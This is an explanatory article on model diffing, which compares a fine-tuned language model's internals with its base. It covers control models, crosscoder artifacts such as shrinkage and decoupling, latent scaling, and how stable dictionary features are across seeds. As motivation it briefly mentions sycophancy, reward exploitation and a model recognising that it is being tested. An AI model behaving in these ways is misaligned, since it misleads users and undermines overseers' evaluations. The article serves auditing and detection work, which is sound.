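# Choosing control models for comparing fine-tuned networks with their base models

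## What does a model diff compare, and why does it need a control?

Model diffing compares the internals of two related neural networks, usually one before and one after fine-tuning, to find what the training changed. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and researchers apply it mostly to large language models. A typical result is a list of concepts that only one model appears to represent, or that one model uses more strongly. Each difference may come from the training method, the training data, chance or the measuring tool, and researchers need further models to tell these causes apart. A control model is trained in the same way as the model under study except for the one factor whose effect the researcher wants to test.

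### What fine-tuning does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of material. This changes the weights, and the model might start answering questions instead of just continuing the text. The saved weights from which a fine-tuning run starts are its base checkpoint. A base checkpoint may itself be fine-tuned. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the successive checkpoints of the public model OLMo 2 1B as base, SFT, DPO, RLVR (a form of reinforcement learning) and Instruct. The DPO stage therefore starts from the SFT checkpoint, which is already instruction-tuned.

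Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. If an example pairs the prompt "How long do I boil an egg?" with a written reply, training raises the probability the model gives to each word of that reply.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. Both changes are measured from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before DPO training. If the preferred answer to a question about eggs is polite and the rejected one is rude, Δ grows as the polite answer becomes more likely relative to the rude one.

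Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, needs no written answers. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and a scoring rule assigns each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to 17 × 6 are right, the rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the right ones more likely. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) contrasts GRPO, which keeps drawing new answers from the current model, with DPO, which learns from a fixed set. Two GRPO runs on the same questions therefore train on different text.

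All of these methods can adjust every weight in the network (full-parameter training) or use LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the update can use. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, while a rank-16 update to it has 65,536 parameters. For a model with three billion parameters, *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) reports 1.8 million added parameters at rank 4 and 7.4 million at rank 16. The latter is about 0.25% of the model's parameter count.

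### Features and the tools that find them

Most model diffs compare activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes text. Interpreting these numbers one at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they can usually interpret as one concept each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a feature predict the presence of its concept and also play a causal role in how the model expresses it. By that standard, the output of a diffing tool is a list of candidate features.

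The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation vector *h* as a sum *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are learned directions, together called the dictionary, and almost all the *z*'s are zero. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the *z*'s. For the last word of "the night train to Lisbon", an SAE with 30,000 directions might use forty, including one for cities and one for railways. To compare two models, a researcher can train an SAE on the base model, run the same probe text through both models, and see which *z*'s differ.

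A crosscoder is essentially an SAE trained on both models' activations joined end to end. Each feature has a single *z* for a given piece of text but two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. If the railway feature's direction has length 1.0 in both models, the feature counts as shared. If the length were 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and nearly zero in the base, the feature would count as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and a researcher would be tempted to say that fine-tuning had created it.

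### Where the idea came from

The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a "diff" shows the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic note that introduced crosscoders, traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and to a talk Chris Olah gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. Programmers review a change to working code without rereading the whole program, and the hope was that safety reviewers could likewise review a new model by studying how it differs from one already in use. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* brought the phrase to a wider audience and proposed using model diffing during training, with an overseer following how the model's concepts change as it learns. The LessWrong wiki credits that post with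 introducing the phrase and Anthropic's interpretability team with popularising it.

Older methods for comparing two networks mostly scored the overall similarity of their representations. Such a score is of limited use to a reviewer who wants to know what changed.

Model diffing is appealing partly because it studies only what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the training before it, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Much worrying behaviour also arises during fine-tuning, such as flattering the user or exploiting flaws in the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025)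 asks whether model diffing could have prevented the release. Ordinary evaluations test only for what their designers had in mind, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they could have caught the sycophancy only if they had been designed to look for it. Anthropic has already used diffing in a pre-release audit, to follow how internal signs that a model recognised it was being tested changed over training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) recommends that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of pre-release safety evaluation.

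This kind of audit is meant to help developers decide what to change. A developer who believes that reinforcement learning produced a bad feature will change the reinforcement learning, which wastes effort if the feature came from somewhere else.

### Four claims of rising strength

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) state in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* that a diff attributes every difference between a base model and its descendant to training. They divide a run into three ingredients: the base checkpoint, the recipe (the objective, data, hyperparameters and number of steps), and the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples and the initial values of a LoRA adapter. The base model is a crude control. It had none of the fine-tuning objective, data or training steps, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model gives their combined effect.

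A claim that DPO caused a change is also a claim about what would have happened without DPO, all else being equal. Nobody can observe that counterfactual in a run that used DPO, so a control model stands in for it. Barez and colleagues describe this design as a forked-run experiment, in which researchers start several training runs from one checkpoint, vary a single factor, and compare the resulting models.

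The conclusion a model diff supports depends on which factor varies between the models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model by DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer declines a dangerous request and the rejected one complies. A crosscoder trained on the model before and after fine-tuning finds a feature that activates on requests for weapons instructions and whose decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. The developer calls it the refusal feature and wants to report that DPO created it, but first trains more models from the same base and measures the average projection of each model's activations onto the feature's direction over the same 500 dangerous requests.

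| Model | Training, starting from the base | Refusal feature (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.1 |
| Model under study | DPO on refusal pairs | 2.0 |
| Three reruns | The same recipe with new seeds | 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 |
| Cookery control | DPO on pairs about cooking, same number of steps | 0.3 |
| SFT control | SFT on the preferred answers from the refusal pairs, same number of steps | 1.9 |

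The weakest claim is that *the two models differ*. Testing it requires only the base as a control, measured with the same tool on the same text. A reading of 2.0 in the fine-tuned model doesn't show a difference by itself, since the base might have read 2.0 as well. Chen and colleagues call the comparison with the base the matched-base control.

A stronger claim is that *the models differ by more than a rerun would*. To test it, the developer uses reruns of the same recipe as the comparison models. In the table, the four DPO runs lie within 0.5 of one another and at least 1.6 from the base, so the change comes from the recipe and not from one seed. If the reruns had come out at 0.2, 1.1 and 2.4, the developer's finding would apply only to a single run. Only experiments can determine how far apart reruns actually fall.

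Reruns cannot support the next claim, that *the difference comes from what the data taught*, because they all used the same data. Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, whatever the examples are about, and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) warns against taking "a property of all fine-tuning as evidence about alignment". The cookery control had as much DPO as the model under study, but none of its examples taught refusal. Its reading of 0.3 suggests that the refusal examples mattered. A reading of 1.8 would have meant that DPO on almost anything, or perhaps almost any kind of training, brings out the feature.

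The cookery pairs differ from the refusal pairs not only in subject but also in vocabulary and length, which a more careful control would match. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a study of models trained on another model's word choices, uses four controls, each for a different rival explanation. One keeps exactly the same collection of chosen words but reassigns them to prompts so that they match the original choices only half the time. Any effect of word frequency remains, while an effect that depends on which word goes with which prompt should weaken.

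The developer set out to make the strongest claim, that *the difference comes from the training method*. This claim needs a comparison model that learned the same behavior by another method. The SFT control did, and its value of 1.9 is inside the range of the DPO runs. So the developer can't report that DPO created a refusal feature. The table supports the claim that training on these refusals produced the feature, by either method.

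Even if the SFT control had given a value of 0.3, the evidence for attributing the difference to DPO would have been incomplete. The SFT run trained only on the preferred answers, while the DPO run also trained on the rejected ones, so the two differ in data as well as method. A clean match is even harder for GRPO, which has no fixed set of answers that another method could also train on. The cookery and SFT controls are also single runs here, and each would need to be repeated before anyone relied on its result.

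### Controls on the models and controls on the tool

All the controls in the table change the models, but the numbers also depend on how refusal is measured. In this example, the refusal direction came from a crosscoder trained on the base model and the model under study, so the measurement is not neutral. The cookery control might represent refusal along a slightly different direction. Its low reading would then reflect a poor fit with the crosscoder's dictionary more than the absence of the concept.

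A control can therefore also keep the models fixed and vary the tool that measures them. The researcher can retrain the dictionary, replace it with one made of random directions, or change the probe text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, built such a check into their method, which continues training a base-model SAE in stages. As Barez and colleagues describe the procedure, one stage uses the fine-tuning text with the base model, another uses the original text with the fine-tuned model, and the last uses the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. A feature that appears as soon as the text changes is a product of the text, so one that appears only in the last stage is a better candidate for something that fine-tuning introduced.

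Comparing more models is no substitute for checking the tool. A crosscoder's training penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the concept. If that happens in the comparison with the model under study, it may well happen in every rerun, and the agreement among the reruns will then make a false discovery look reliable.

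## Are features that look new really absent from the base model?

Most features that look new are also in the base model, at least with the crosscoder design that Anthropic first published. Minder and colleagues trained one on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and it marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. When they checked each one against the base model's activations, they found about two thirds of them there too. These errors came from the loss function used to train the crosscoder.

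### How a crosscoder labels a feature

Suppose both models read the same passage. Call the base model's activation vector at the chosen layer *h* and the fine-tuned model's *h′* (from here on, a prime marks the fine-tuned model). The crosscoder's encoder combines the two vectors into a single activation for each feature:

*z* = max(0, *e*·*h* + *e′*·*h′* + *b*)

Here *e*, *e′* and *b* are learned. The decoder then rebuilds each vector with that model's own directions (plus a constant term, left out here):

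*h* ≈ *ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

*h′* ≈ *ĥ′* = *z*₁*d′*₁ + *z*₂*d′*₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over the text,

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + ‖*h′* − *ĥ′*‖² + μ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d′*ᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity term, an L1 penalty with strength μ.

Lindsey and colleagues' penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. They could instead have used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(‖*d*‖² + ‖*d′*‖²). If *d′* has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the concatenated length, so the sum penalizes weak directions far more. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's follow-up note, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write that the concatenated version yields no exclusive features.

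After training, researchers classify each feature by its relative decoder norm:

*N* = ½ [1 + (‖*d′*‖ − ‖*d*‖) / max(‖*d′*‖, ‖*d*‖)]

*N* is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has zero length, and 0 when the fine-tuned direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if *N* is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. When the base direction is shorter, *N* equals 1 − *r*/2, where *r* is the base direction's length divided by the fine-tuned direction's length. A "chat-only" feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its fine-tuned direction.

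Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation, and Minder and colleagues later concluded that the clean three-way split is an artifact of the crosscoder's training loss.

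### How the penalty erases a real base direction

The first artifact is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose that a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, and set both *z* and μ to 1. The crosscoder has to choose a length for the base direction:

| Length of base direction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
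| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

A length of zero gives the lowest loss, even though it leaves the concept out of the base model's reconstruction. In this simple setting, the best length is always the true strength minus μ/2, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction also shrinks, from 1.0 to 0.5, but stays above zero. *N* is therefore 1, where the correct lengths would have given 0.8, so a concept that fine-tuning strengthened by a factor of 2.5 looks like one that fine-tuning created.

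The second artifact, *latent decoupling*, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. When *z* is 1, a shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one with only a base direction and the other with only a chat direction, have a total penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 and reconstruct the activations just as well, so the loss is the same for both solutions.

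Splitting the concept by model can also reduce the number of features the dictionary needs. Suppose a refusal concept is active on weapons requests in both models, on insults only in the chat model and on medical questions only in the base model. An accurate dictionary needs three features, one for each kind of prompt. The L1 crosscoder achieves the same loss with two, one per model. The chat model's feature then looks new, although the base model represents weapons requests in the same way.

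Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical). In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never active together. In those pairs, fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses a concept rather than whether it has the concept.

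Both artifacts are faults of the dictionary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that an apparent difference between models can arise partly from dictionary training.

### Checking a feature against the base model

Minder and colleagues built a test for these artifacts, which they call *latent scaling*. It takes the feature's direction in the chat model and fits it to the base model's activations. Over many passages, it finds the coefficient *s* that minimises Σ‖*s z d′* − *h*‖², which is

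*s* = Σ *z*(*d′*·*h*) / (‖*d′*‖² Σ *z*²)

It finds a second coefficient, *s′*, in the same way from the chat model's activations *h′*. The ratio ν = *s*/*s′* is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one present equally in both. In the shrinkage example, *s* is 0.8 and *s′* is 2, so ν is 0.4, which is the concept's true relative strength. The ratio is safer than *s* alone because other concepts that overlap with *d′* can make *s* positive even when the base model lacks the feature.

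ν also depends on how often the concept occurs. If a feature is active on 100 passages and the base model represents the concept on only 30 of them, at the same strength as the chat model, ν is about 0.3.

Two variants of the ratio distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. The *error ratio* fits the direction to what the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained, and a high value points to complete shrinkage. The *reconstruction ratio* fits it to the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model, and a high value points to decoupling, because other features already represent the concept. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They also computed both ratios for a sample of shared features as a positive control. Many supposedly chat-only features had reconstruction ratios in the same range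 as the shared ones.

The table gives their counts for five pairs of models. "False" means that an apparently exclusive feature had a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK columns are for a modified crosscoder, described below.

| What the fine-tuning did | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
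| Chat tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Chat tuning, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medical tuning of the Gemma chat model | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on a 1.5B reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone crediting changes to a training method, because a researcher who relied on the L1 crosscoder would have reported that reinforcement learning created 59 features and been wrong about at least 58 of them. Artifacts made up a larger share of the features that looked new in the two narrower fine-tunes than in any of the chat models. This is expected if narrow training adds little that is new while the crosscoder keeps producing the same kinds of artifacts.

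The problem also appears in a crosscoder that another team trained independently. For their *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same Gemma models. Of its 16,384 features, 265 were chat-only. Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to it and found even higher error ratios than in their own crosscoder, a sign of frequent shrinkage.

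The number of features that pass the test depends on how strict it is. For Gemma, 1,044 of the 3,176 features are not labeled "false". Only 201 features in the L1 crosscoder have ratios below 0.4, and only 13 are below 0.2. A paper could report any of these numbers as the count of new features, so it should also give the distribution of ν. Minder and colleagues estimate that the check takes only six hours on one H100 GPU per crosscoder.

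### What BatchTopK fixes and what it leaves

The BatchTopK crosscoder has no L1 penalty. For a batch of *n* inputs, it ranks all the values of *z*(‖*d*‖ + ‖*d′*‖), keeps the largest *n* × *k* and sets the rest to zero. An input may use more or fewer than *k* features, as long as the batch averages *k*. The loss doesn't penalize the length of a kept feature's directions. In the shrinkage example, this leaves only the squared error, which is smallest at the correct length of 0.4.

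BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of twins takes up two of the limited places on a passage where the concept is active in both models, while a shared feature takes up only one. Minder and colleagues found that no chat-only feature in their BatchTopK crosscoder had a near-parallel twin among the features outside the chat-leaning range.

For Gemma, switching from L1 to BatchTopK cut the number of chat-only features from 3,176 to 134, and only one of the 134 was false. BatchTopK also found more real differences, with 301 features whose ratios were below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Many of the 134 are easy to interpret. One is active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user insults French people, and another does the reverse. Others respond to false statements by the user or to personal questions about the model.

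These are much better candidates for features that fine-tuning introduced, but BatchTopK is still biased towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it prefers a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, to an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. The dictionary may therefore never include a small but real change. When they selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but there was also more decoupling and the number of genuine chat-only features did not increase.

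The zeros in the last two rows of the table are therefore hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning may have created no new directions at that layer, or the crosscoder may have missed them. In the reinforcement learning comparison, 22 features did show weaker differences, with ratios below 0.6.

The crosscoder also misses much of what makes the models behave differently. Dumas and colleagues inserted its reconstruction of the chat model's changes into the base activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed about 60% of the gap in predictions, and so did inserting only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct.

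A harder problem is that neither BatchTopK nor latent scaling can tell a new concept from an old one that has moved. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction a model uses for a concept, and latent scaling looks for the concept only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents it equally strongly but at an angle of 80 degrees, ν is about 0.17 and the feature may pass as new. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses. They add that a feature's apparent absence from the base model does not mean that the base lacks any representation that could steer it towards the same behaviour. *The test can show that a direction is new, but not that the concept is.*

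### The cut-offs are part of the result

Every count of exclusive features also depends on where the researcher draws the line, and published studies draw it in different places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not use *N*. They divide one model's direction length by the sum of both and call a feature exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. The rules are easier to compare when converted into the longest direction that the other model may have:

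| Study | Rule for "exclusive" | Other model's direction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Share of combined length above 0.95 | about 5% as long |
| Minder and colleagues | *N* of at least 0.9 | 20% as long |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | *N* of at least 0.7 | 60% as long |

The highest *N* among Minder and colleagues' 134 chat-only features is 0.953, which means the feature's base direction is about 9% as long as its chat direction. None of the 134 would therefore count as exclusive under the Anthropic rule. But that rule was meant for L1 crosscoders, in which the penalty drives many directions to zero, so its cut-off can't simply be applied to crosscoders that use a different sparsity method.

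The 0.7 rule comes from Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two small models from scratch on the same billion or so tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The relative norms showed no clear division into three groups, so moving either cut-off would change the counts. Cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 gave 910 features exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

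Chaudhari and colleagues also had to change the training settings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text. They attributed this to competition for limited capacity, since an exclusive feature helps reconstruct only one model and must be active more often to be as useful as a shared one. They therefore designated some features as shared, giving them identical directions in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. Those values gave poor reconstructions for the two separately trained models, and Chaudhari and colleagues needed about 0.7. They suspect that the earlier values suited a model and its fine-tune, whose activations are much more alike.

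The "shared" label was also unreliable. *N* compares only the lengths of two directions, not where they point. In the separately trained pair, many features counted as shared although their directions were almost unrelated, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a few thousand shared features had poorly aligned or opposed directions. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A search limited to exclusive features would miss all of these features.

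A change in the overall size of the activations can alone move features across a cut-off. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, which shifted all the relative norms upwards. If fine-tuning made every activation more than 25% larger and changed nothing else, every feature would have an *N* above 0.6 and leave the shared range. Rescaling both models' activations to a common size before training the crosscoder avoids this shift. The cut-offs should also stay fixed across all the models in a comparison. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits them separately for each run, which makes its counts harder to compare.

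### What would a crosscoder report if nothing had changed?

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the dictionary for exclusive ones before training starts. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, 6,554 of the 131,072 features (5%) can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 6,554 only the second's, and the remaining 117,964 both. An exclusive feature's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so the design needs no cut-off on *N*. It also removes the pressure to become shared, because the other model's error doesn't affect how an exclusive feature trains.

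To measure accuracy, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had classed as exclusive, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But false positives are the more serious error for a researcher who wants to identify what a training method created.

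They applied the method to models from different developers, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and adding or subtracting its direction changed Qwen's answers accordingly. But most features in the exclusive slots did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method for screening and then checking the results separately. In preliminary trials on base and fine-tuned pairs, they also ran into "mirror features". They link this problem partly to an earlier finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, active in similar contexts.

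One way to measure the false positives would be to compare two identical models, where the correct number of exclusive features is zero. A dedicated-feature crosscoder would still reserve 6,554 slots for features exclusive to each model. Some slots might never become active, but the rest would probably represent ordinary concepts that didn't fit in the shared part. Jiralerspong and Bricken's follow-up check ought to catch these. It uses a separately trained linear map to translate a feature's direction into the other model, adds the translated direction to the activations there, and scores how far the two models' responses differ. If the models are identical, their responses should match.

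A standard crosscoder could pass the same test too easily. Minder and colleagues start the base and chat halves of their crosscoders from the same weights. If the activations were also identical, both halves would receive the same updates throughout training, and every feature would end with an *N* of 0.5. This perfect score would not show whether the crosscoder makes errors when the models differ slightly.

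Comparing two reruns of the same recipe is a more useful null test because the two models differ slightly, as a base model and its fine-tune do, but not in what they were trained to do. Suppose a crosscoder found 130 exclusive features between a base model and its DPO fine-tune, and 110 between two DPO reruns. Few researchers would then attribute the 130 to DPO. A dedicated-feature crosscoder has a fixed number of slots for exclusive features, so the comparison should use the number of features that pass the follow-up check.

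No published study appears to have reported such a false-positive count for identical models or for reruns. The usual quality measures can't replace one. For example, the variant for narrow fine-tuning in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) typically comes within one or two percentage points of standard crosscoders in variance explained, but good reconstruction does not show that the "exclusive" labels are right. Researchers are already using these tools to study training methods. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shportko and colleagues that used dedicated-feature crosscoders to locate tool use induced by reinforcement learning. In studies like this, researchers could train the same crosscoder on two reruns to get a false-positive count to compare with their findings.

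## Would another dictionary or other text show the same difference?

A large difference between two models may well still appear with another dictionary, but the features that describe it will often be different. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have mostly different features just because they started from different random weights. The probe text matters too, since a change in a feature shows up only on text that activates it.

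### How much two dictionaries for one model disagree

SAE features come in no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their features first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

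Training more SAEs finds counterparts for more features, but only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was paired with in another SAE was active on stray characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear again in another SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports high-scoring automatic labels even for features from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although few of those features recurred from one SAE to the next.

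This rules out the most obvious method of model diffing, which is to train one SAE on each model and look for features without a counterpart. If only 30% of 131,000 features match when both SAEs are trained on the same model, the other 92,000 or so would look like effects of fine-tuning even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. A researcher who does compare separate SAEs needs a second SAE trained on the base model to measure how many features go unmatched when the model hasn't changed.

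*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to follow a model through pretraining because a crosscoder's features are already paired across models. But a crosscoder still starts from random weights, and although those trained from three different seeds reconstructed the activations about equally well, they may have learned different features.

### What makes a feature reproducible

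Small dictionaries match across seeds much more closely than large ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, in one series of SAEs, 91.8% of features matched across seeds at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice as many features active at a time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with just 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.886. A dictionary this small can support claims about broad kinds of behaviour, but it has too few features to include one as narrow as requests for bomb-making instructions.

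Making the dictionary wider doesn't add many reproducible features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred across seeds, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that stability also depends on *k*, the number of features a TopK SAE keeps active for each token. They trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds at each setting, using 8,192 features and a billion tokens, and called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other seeds.

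| Active features per token (*k*) | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Features that almost never activate do not explain the collapse at *k* = 256, because even among regularly used features only about 16% were stable. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because Lim and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same partner.

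Longer training makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as either stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. They call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other SAEs, and they trained 96 SAEs in their main experiment.

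An unstable feature may still reflect real structure, because two SAEs can describe the same subspace using different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features approximated another SAE's unstable features well, although the individual features did not match. In a test on artificial data, they placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

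A feature with no match in the other dictionary may belong to a region that the dictionary divides differently. Before calling the feature new, a researcher can check whether the other dictionary's features already span its direction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features contribute little. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A hidden behaviour may depend on a rare feature, so their small contribution is only partly reassuring for a safety audit.

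A stable feature can also be inaccurate. In the same study, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%, against 9.8% for TopK SAEs with about as many active features), but they explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). An L1 penalty also made thousands of crosscoder features look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when the base model already had them. If an error comes from the loss function, retraining with a new seed will probably reproduce it.

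A researcher who can train only one dictionary can still estimate which of its features would recur in another. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, and it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's ten nearest neighbours were to it. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

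High agreement between two training runs means little if both started from the same weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a retraining check on a vision-language model in which 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature at the same position in the other run. Dictionaries that start from independent random weights would put a concept at the same position only by chance, so this check mainly shows that training moves features consistently from a given start.

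### Keeping the dictionary fixed

The simplest way to keep differences between dictionary seeds out of a comparison is to use one base-model SAE for every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues did this for their SFT, DPO and GRPO runs on Qwen3 1.7B. Feature 512 then has the same direction for every checkpoint, and none of the fine-tuned models influenced it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure* (2026) describes the same design for image generators. The SAE is trained only on the original model, then used to encode both that model and a copy edited to remove a concept.

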